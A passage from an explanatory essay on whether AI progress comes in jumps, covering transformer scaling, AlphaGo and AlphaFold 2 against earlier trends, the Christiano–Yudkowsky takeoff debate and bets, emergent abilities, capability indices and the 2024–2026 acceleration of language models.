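| Small experiment, loss of 5.3 | 7.9-fold | 1.5 |
| Small experiment, loss of 4.4 | 29-fold | 2.4 |
| Compute of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77-fold | 3.1 |
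| Compute of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352-fold | 4.2 |

The transformer is worth from a year and a half to more than four years, depending on the scale. None of the figures reaches ten years, and the largest is close to AlexNet's lead over the earlier ImageNet trend. The figures also overstate the gain, because methods were already improving along with compute before 2017. If better methods were already cutting the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, the average rate Ho and colleagues found, the 77-fold gain would be worth less than two years.

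A scale-dependent gain looks more like a change of slope than a jump. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM's avoidable loss falls by about 9% a year and a transformer's by about 12%. In the first year, ordinary differences between models could easily hide that gap. After ten years, the LSTM would have 39% of its original avoidable loss and the transformer 27%.

This makes such inventions hard to recognise early. A laboratory that tests a new design on small networks may see too small a saving to justify switching, and a design that does slightly worse at small scale could still do better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as reduce the benefit from them. They also point out that companies with the most compute gain the most from such a change. A large company gets the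 350-fold saving from the same published paper that gives a student with one GPU the 8-fold saving.

### Vision transformers

In image recognition, the transformer looked worse until researchers tested it at large scale. In 2020 a Google team applied it to photographs by cutting each one into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and treating the squares as words. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares, and attention links every square to every other.

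These vision transformers did worse than ResNets of similar size when trained only on the ImageNet contest's 1.3 million pictures. With about 14 million labelled pictures, the two performed roughly equally well. With 300 million, from the Google collection that Sun and colleagues had used in 2017, the vision transformers did better.

The likely reason is that the shared filters of a convolutional network build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an edge looks the same everywhere, while a vision transformer has to learn from examples which squares are relevant to each other. The built-in assumptions help when there are few training pictures, but with enough pictures a transformer can learn something better than those assumptions.

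AlexNet had also needed a large dataset to beat the older method. Hand-designed features easily beat a version of it trained from scratch on the small Caltech 101 collection, and it needed ImageNet to win. Eight years later, ImageNet's contest set was too small for the first vision transformers, which would have looked like a step backwards if trained only on that set. Researchers later found training methods that reduced the need for data, so part of the early deficit came from the team's training methods rather than the design.

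## AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the dispute over what such jumps predict

People arguing about sudden progress in AI often cite two later results from DeepMind alongside AlexNet. AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in 2015 and one of the world's best in 2016. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. AlphaGo was about five years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, and by late 2017 its successors were at least ten years ahead. There is too little data to say firmly how far ahead of the trend AlphaFold 2 was, and estimates range from one to twelve years.

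### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. The best programs before AlphaGo played out thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and favoured the moves that led to wins. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, had brought them to strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the search and added two kinds of convolutional network, which treat the 19 × 19 board as a picture.

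*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a policy network, which suggests promising moves, on 30 million positions from games that people had played online. It predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The team also trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo's networks played against themselves. An earlier version trained on multiple positions from each game had memorised the results, because those positions were so alike.

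At each step of the search, AlphaGo explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) ∝ P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried 39 times gets a bonus proportional to 0.01. An untried move with P = 0.1 gets a bonus ten times as large, so the search soon tries it. AlphaGo evaluates each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout.

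Removing either half of that average weakened AlphaGo. The team measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank, or dan. On a single machine, AlphaGo rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the playouts.

### The Go trend before and after 2015

Before AlphaGo, Go programs gained about one dan a year. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* takes this rate from KGS, a server where programs play against people, and warns that figures from before programs joined the server are poor. This is about 230 Elo points a year, which can serve as the trend in the discontinuity formula. The table starts from Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in DeepMind's tests. The later ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser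 and colleagues.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain, in years of earlier progress | Years ahead of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.3 | about 5 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

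Together, the versions amounted to 14 years of progress in about two years, which put AlphaGo Zero 12 years ahead of the earlier trend, although no single version was ten years ahead of the one before.

Paul Christiano reached a similar figure by another method. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he first estimated that AlphaGo was five or six years ahead of the trend. A few hours later he put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead. He lowered this to about ten to account for faster hardware and for ratings based on games between similar programs, which tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that powerful AI is likely to arrive suddenly and disastrously, suspected that someone had picked the scale in hindsight to make the result look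 predictable. Christiano replied that the trend graph dated from before AlphaGo.

*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots ratings from a server where Go programs play one another. The ratings rise slowly until 2012 and are much higher in 2016, after deep learning arrived. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015, so steady progress over those years would also have looked like a jump.

Hardware explains part of AlphaGo's lead. The version that beat the European champion ran on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, while programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. With one GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, only about one dan above Crazy Stone. Brundage (2016) concluded in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but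 that a forecaster should have expected some gain from so much extra money and effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, and a rival program at Facebook had one or two.

Still, hardware alone was not enough. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs and ranked below Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's AI chips and beat AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, by 100 games to none. It learned without human games, by training its network to predict the moves its own search selected. Replacing the earlier convolutional design with ResNet's shortcuts added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. At the old pace, either gain would have taken more than two and a half years.

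A forecaster would have done better by extending the trend than by asking a leading expert. Brundage reports that in 2011 Yamashita projected superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Not long before it happened, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought it was about a decade away.

### What AlphaFold 2 added, and its scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years a contest called CASP gives teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score is

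GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A model with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% scores 70.

When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so programs can compare related proteins from many species for clues about which parts lie close together. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a convolutional network to predict the distance between every pair of amino acids, and a separate procedure then adjusted the chain's shape to fit those distances. AlphaFold 2 combined these stages in a single network, which uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, to compare related sequences and pairs of amino acids, and predicts the positions directly. Training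 can therefore use errors in the final shape to adjust every layer, much as AlexNet's training used errors in classifying images.

On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87.0 in 2020. If the rise from 2016 to 2018 is taken as the trend, AlphaFold 2 was 1.0 year ahead when progress is measured by the score itself, 4.1 years ahead when measured by the logarithm of the shortfall from a perfect score, and 11.7 years ahead when measured by the reciprocal of that shortfall.

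That trend is based on two results, and the second was itself a surprise. Scores had hardly improved in the decade before 2016, so a trend that included those years would make the jumps from both AlphaFold versions look enormous. If we assume scores were rising by one point a year, the 2018 result alone came 17 years early. The proteins also change with every contest, so a difference of a point or two between years means little.

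A comparison with the other teams avoids some of this. The runner-up in 2018 scored 52.5, so about two thirds of that year's improvement would have happened without DeepMind. At that pace, the other teams would have needed another five and a half years to reach 87.0, which AlphaFold 2 reached in two. By this estimate, AlphaFold 2 was about three and a half years ahead of its field, close to AlexNet's figure, although the pace is again based on a single interval.

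### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from these results. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about "takeoff", the passage from today's AI to AI that transforms the world. Christiano's case has four steps:

1. Researchers take the easy gains first, so a heavily funded field has few left. A missing trick can suddenly rescue one team's project, but it rarely lifts the best result in the field.
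2. Large jumps happen where few people have invested. Go was such a place. Individual programmers held the record until a large laboratory took an interest, and the resulting jump was worth a few years.
3. Money will concentrate on powerful AI, because the profits will be obvious in advance. Christiano guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected that to grow into trillions.
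4. By the time AI can transform the economy, then, many well-funded competitors will be working on it, and somebody will already have built a slightly weaker system that does nearly as much.

Chess, which attracted far more effort than Go, fits this account. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows only one jump that stands out, equal to four years of progress, in 2008.

The argument predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, several times anything in modern records, so people would have years of unmistakable warning. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion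 in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but argued that this is not very informative, because historians can nearly always find them afterwards. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, yet produced almost no power.

The reactor also illustrates his main claim, that similar components need not give similar performance. Suppose each neutron in a pile leads on average to k new ones. After 10,000 rounds, a pile with k = 0.999 has about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, and a pile with k = 1.001 has about 22,000 for every one. The two values of k differ by only a fifth of a percent. AlphaGo, he argued, likewise contained only a small amount of new technology and still broke the trend in Go.

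His favourite example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a large improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness from the start and should find such improvements early. This reply weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't rule out thresholds, because a company can only adopt an improvement after somebody has discovered it.

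Yudkowsky also doubted that investors fund the right work. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while the world was spending vastly more on other kinds of transport. He thought trillions of dollars could likewise flow into AI while the decisive prototype came from an area in which hardly anyone had invested. Christiano found this unlikely for current AI, because the same methods serve nearly every purpose and new ideas increasingly compete with building a somewhat larger model.

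### What AlexNet says about each argument

Dropout, a technique used in AlexNet, was the kind of sudden fix that Christiano thought rare at the top of a field. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders about one missing technique. Christiano said this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota" (the state of the art). Dropout put Hinton's group ahead of hand-designed features in 2012, a few months before AlexNet set the contest record.

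Christiano's explanation of where jumps occur holds up better. Many researchers worked on image recognition, but very few were training large networks on GPUs, and AlexNet needed only two $500 graphics cards to win. When so little has been invested in an approach, easy gains remain. Later advances such as ResNet, which came after companies had started investing, were closer to trend.

The weakness of Christiano's theory is that it depends on what counts as the field. If the field is computer vision, AlexNet was a jump in a busy field. If it is large GPU-trained networks, the jump came from a neglected approach, as Christiano would expect. Someone who chooses between these definitions after seeing the result can explain almost anything, an objection similar to Yudkowsky's complaint about precursors. To predict with the theory, one has to count the money and people behind each approach beforehand.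 In 2011, that count would have identified neural networks as a place where a jump was possible, but not its date or size.

AlphaFold 2 is harder for Christiano to explain than AlphaGo. His account would put the main jump in 2018, when DeepMind, a large laboratory, entered protein prediction. The bigger gain came two years later, when DeepMind used a new design. DeepMind may have greatly increased its spending in between, but academic groups had worked on the problem for decades, and it was hardly neglected. Christiano said at the time that he did not know how large the academic community was.

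### What they predicted for the 2020s

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to find forecasts on which they disagreed, but they found few. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky described his expectation as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", which is compatible with almost anything that might happen before then.

Christiano's prediction about AI investment has held up well. He expected a rapid and continuing rise, while Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy and called spending in the trillions "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were together spending several hundred billion dollars a year on capital projects, largely data centres for AI. That is still less than trillions a year, but it is far closer to what Christiano expected than to what Yudkowsky did.

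His more detailed business forecasts did worse. He expected Nvidia to lose its large profit margin and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, and suggested comparing it with the chip manufacturer TSMC. From September 2021 to mid-2024, Nvidia's share price rose more than fivefold, while TSMC's less than doubled. He also expected annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to start below $10 million and double each year, which would give less than $160 million after four doublings. Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year within months of its release in 2025. These errors are only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would surprise him much.

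The clearest test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the odds that he and Yudkowsky gave of an AI being able to win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, without tools or internet access.

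One can score such a forecast by comparing the probabilities that each person gave to what happened:

credit to Yudkowsky = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

So an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable to update less. Some commenters doubted that the result met the exact terms, while others thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's original wording, which required only that the capability exist.

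The result is better evidence about the speed of progress than about its smoothness. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, but Christiano had noted that automated theorem proving had little funding and many easy gains left, and his theory allows jumps in such fields. The gold also followed a near miss in 2024, when a DeepMind system finished one point short, although it took far longer than the contest allows on some problems. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, and OpenAI's model failed to solve the hardest problem in 2025.

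The prediction that matters most to Christiano, that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, is still unresolved. World output was still growing by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but both men recognised that Yudkowsky could collect on the bet early only if the end of the world were already in sight.

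## Language models from 2020 to 2026: steady averages, sudden scores and a faster trend

As developers add compute, language models get smoothly better at predicting text, but their scores on individual tests can go from near zero to nearly perfect within a year. Averaged over many tests, progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the first models trained to reason step by step appeared. By the end of that year, those models were between one and four years ahead of the earlier trend. No release since has been more than a few months ahead of the new, faster trend.

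### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these predictions into a loss. The model assigns a probability to each token in a text it has not seen, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50% and 3.00 for one given 5%.

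In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss of transformers follows a power law,

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute, divided in the best way between a larger network and more text. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind separated the two uses of compute in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

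L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the estimated minimum loss for any model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.94 with only slightly more compute. The third term, which depends on D, accounts for 0.25 of Gopher's 0.30 of avoidable loss, so more text would have helped Gopher far more than more parameters.

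OpenAI used a similar curve to plan GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict the finished model's loss on its own code.

Curves like these describe one method at many sizes. Nobody can use them to predict a new method, or to tell which tasks a model with a loss of 1.94 will be able to do that a model with a loss of 1.99 won't.

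### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected examples, including arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models got almost none of it right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

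In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten words long and earns credit only if every word is right. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of success = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per word | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
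| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when all ten of its words are correct, raising accuracy per word from 80% to 95% lifts the success rate from 11% to 60%. The larger gain from 50% to 80% lifts it only from 0.1% to 11%, and a model with 50% accuracy per word would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option as most likely. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the jump became a fairly smooth rise. They also deliberately made a small convolutional network for reading handwritten digits,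 of the kind LeCun had built, appear to acquire its skill suddenly by giving it credit only for reading every digit in a set correctly.

Jason Wei answered in a blog post that the strict scoring rule is often the one people care about. Someone adding up a restaurant bill has no use for a total with three of its four digits right. This is a good defence of the tests, but a researcher who tracks accuracy per word can still predict the rise in fully correct answers.

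It is hard to know beforehand which smooth quantity to track. Schaeffer and a larger group found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on how a model's probabilities shift among the wrong options. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a more direct objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compared models by loss instead of size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and this pattern remained under smoother scoring rules. Scoring rules probably explain many of the reported jumps, but some tasks seem to have a threshold.

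These studies plot scores against size, compute or loss, whereas a discontinuity is a jump over time. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, so an ability that appears somewhere within a tenfold range of compute may look sudden on a graph and still take more than a year to arrive.

### Combining many tests into one index

Single tests also stop being informative once models have nearly mastered them. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Understanding AI lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Scores rose quickly for three years and then almost stopped rising, although the later models were far better at harder work.

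The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from published scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

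In an invented example, two tests both have a difficulty of 150. On the first, a is 0.2, and models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 score 12%, 50% and 88%. On the second, a is 0.5, and the same models score 0.7%, 50% and 99.3%. Someone who followed only the second test would report a breakthrough, although capability rose by ten points each time.

The index's formula defines its steps as equal, but nobody can check that going from 130 to 140 is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Most estimates are also uncertain by a few points either way.

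### How far ahead the first reasoning models were

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1, the first reasoning models. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mostly to mathematics and programming problems.

The discontinuity formula can be applied to these models' scores on the index. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini in September and 142.7 with the full o1 in December, a gain of 12.7 points in six months. The size of the discontinuity again depends on the earlier trend.

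| Earlier trend | Points per year | Years ahead of schedule by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3.7 |
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Record scores from late 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 1.1 |

The rate in the first row is calculated from two of Epoch AI's scores. Epoch AI gives the other two rates, but warns with the third that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The second row is the most reasonable choice because it covers the most models without relying on those early estimates. On that basis, reasoning models were a smaller jump than AlexNet, which was about four years ahead.

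Like AlexNet's win, o1 began a period of faster progress. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this change of slope is real. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task (judged by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes half the time;
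- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. This is a better test than fitting each curve to the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

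A single straight line forecast the first three measures poorly. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts across those three. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep, so the data show both a jump and a change of slope. Several upward-bending curves forecast about as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

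A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into task lengths and finds that these doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time calculated from its figures was 5.3 months before June 2024 and 4.6 months afterwards, so the trend hardly accelerated. Task length more than tripled in the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which may have been a small jump, but the margins of error on those two estimates are wide.

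The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them the easiest for reinforcement learning. Epoch accepts that the acceleration may be smaller in other subjects. The three measures also aren't independent evidence of acceleration, since they test many of the same models on similar skills.

The date of the change is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October. If the data contain a jump, a fitted line that can bend but not jump will tend to bend early, which may explain the April date.

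### One company at a time

The acceleration of 2024 came mostly from OpenAI's models. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Epoch's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to November 2025, and by about 23 points a year from then until June 2026.

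Many people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI systems that help with its research. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. If so, the two accelerations that appear in the industry's combined record came from the same invention.

As in the ImageNet contest, the best score at any time depends both on which methods exist and on which ones the leading competitors have adopted.

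### Claude Fable 5.2 and ARC-AGI-3

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous record, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. At 14 points a year,

(174 − 169) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years

or about four months of progress before subtracting the time elapsed. The best score was still 162.5 in early August, so the record that Fable 5.2 broke was at most about three months old. The discontinuity is therefore between one and four months. A comparison over a longer period gives a similar answer. Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points more than Claude Fable 5, which had come out five months earlier, and that is ten months of progress in five.

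A five-point lead is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later.

Over the same months, however, scores on one test jumped. ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

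The discontinuity formula can't be applied here because a record that begins near zero has no earlier rate of progress. Under the formula behind the index, though, such a rise doesn't require a leap in general capability. Between March and November the best index score rose from 158.6 to 174. For a test score to rise from 1% to 79% over those 15.4 points, the test's slope, a, has to be about 0.38. Scores on a test that steep rise from 10% to 90% over 11.5 index points, a gain that takes ten months at the usual pace.

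This calculation shows only that a steep test and a fairly steady trend could together produce the result. Developers may also have worked on this kind of puzzle once the test was public. Scores also depend heavily on the setup, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, had a similar history. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

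### OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026

In 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, although loss is supposed to be the smooth measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as part of a proposal that companies use loss to set shared safety limits. The figures cover 13 models, measured after they had learned to predict text and before any reinforcement learning.

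overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are low because the test text is computer code, which is easier to predict than prose. GPT-4 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the later model as if it were choosing among 2.1.

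This small improvement per token compounds over a passage, as accuracy per word does. On average, the later model gives a passage of ten tokens about 4.5 times the probability that GPT-4 gives it. For a passage of 100 tokens, the factor is about three million.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. After t years on a trend k times as fast as the old one, a measure is (k − 1) × t years ahead of schedule. By November 2026, nine months after the bend,

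(7.1 − 1) × 0.75 ≈ 4.6 years

so OpenAI's loss was slightly further ahead of its old trend than AlexNet had been. The margin is wide. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate as an acceleration of between four and ten times, which would put the loss between two and seven years ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the curve and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the average loss per token. This change could shift the early points but would not explain a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact.

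Capability scores have accelerated much less than the loss. But between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, while the capability index rose by more than 25 points. Training after the prediction stage must have produced nearly all of that gain.

Anthropic's models also improved on benchmarks while their loss barely changed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Radar Digital reports from the same post that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the index. For models whose weights anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that index scores at a fixed loss rise about half as fast as the best score overall, with a range of 35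 to 75%, so tracking only the loss would miss roughly half of those models' progress.

### Better methods or more compute

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Training compute has been growing about 4.1-fold a year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing compute about 25-fold a year, with methods contributing 56% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study by Ho and others found a 2.8-fold yearly gain from methods, but it measured only how well models predict text, which leaves out reinforcement learning.

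Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gives even more credit to methods. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set records, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year after GPT-4, a leading model of mid-2026 would have used about 2 × 10²⁷, at least twenty times as much as most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

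"Most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of Kaplan's figures, a commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models, including Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. Another post there notes that the limit includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic is not hiding a large second stage of training.

Cheap final runs can also depend on expensive research. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

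software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI assistants make researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 2.1-fold. It speeds up fourfold if the company also buys four times as much compute for experiments.

METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the extra compute. The exponents are assumptions, and the dispute is partly about how to attribute the gains from extra compute, since Tadepalli expects a company to buy more compute because its researchers can now make better use of it.

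Better methods are therefore a better-supported explanation than more compute for the progress of individual models since 2024, and reinforcement learning for reasoning is the clearest example. Compute probably contributed more than the size of the final training runs suggests.

### Did forecasters miss a jump or underestimate a trend?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, made some of the forecasts himself. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

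| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
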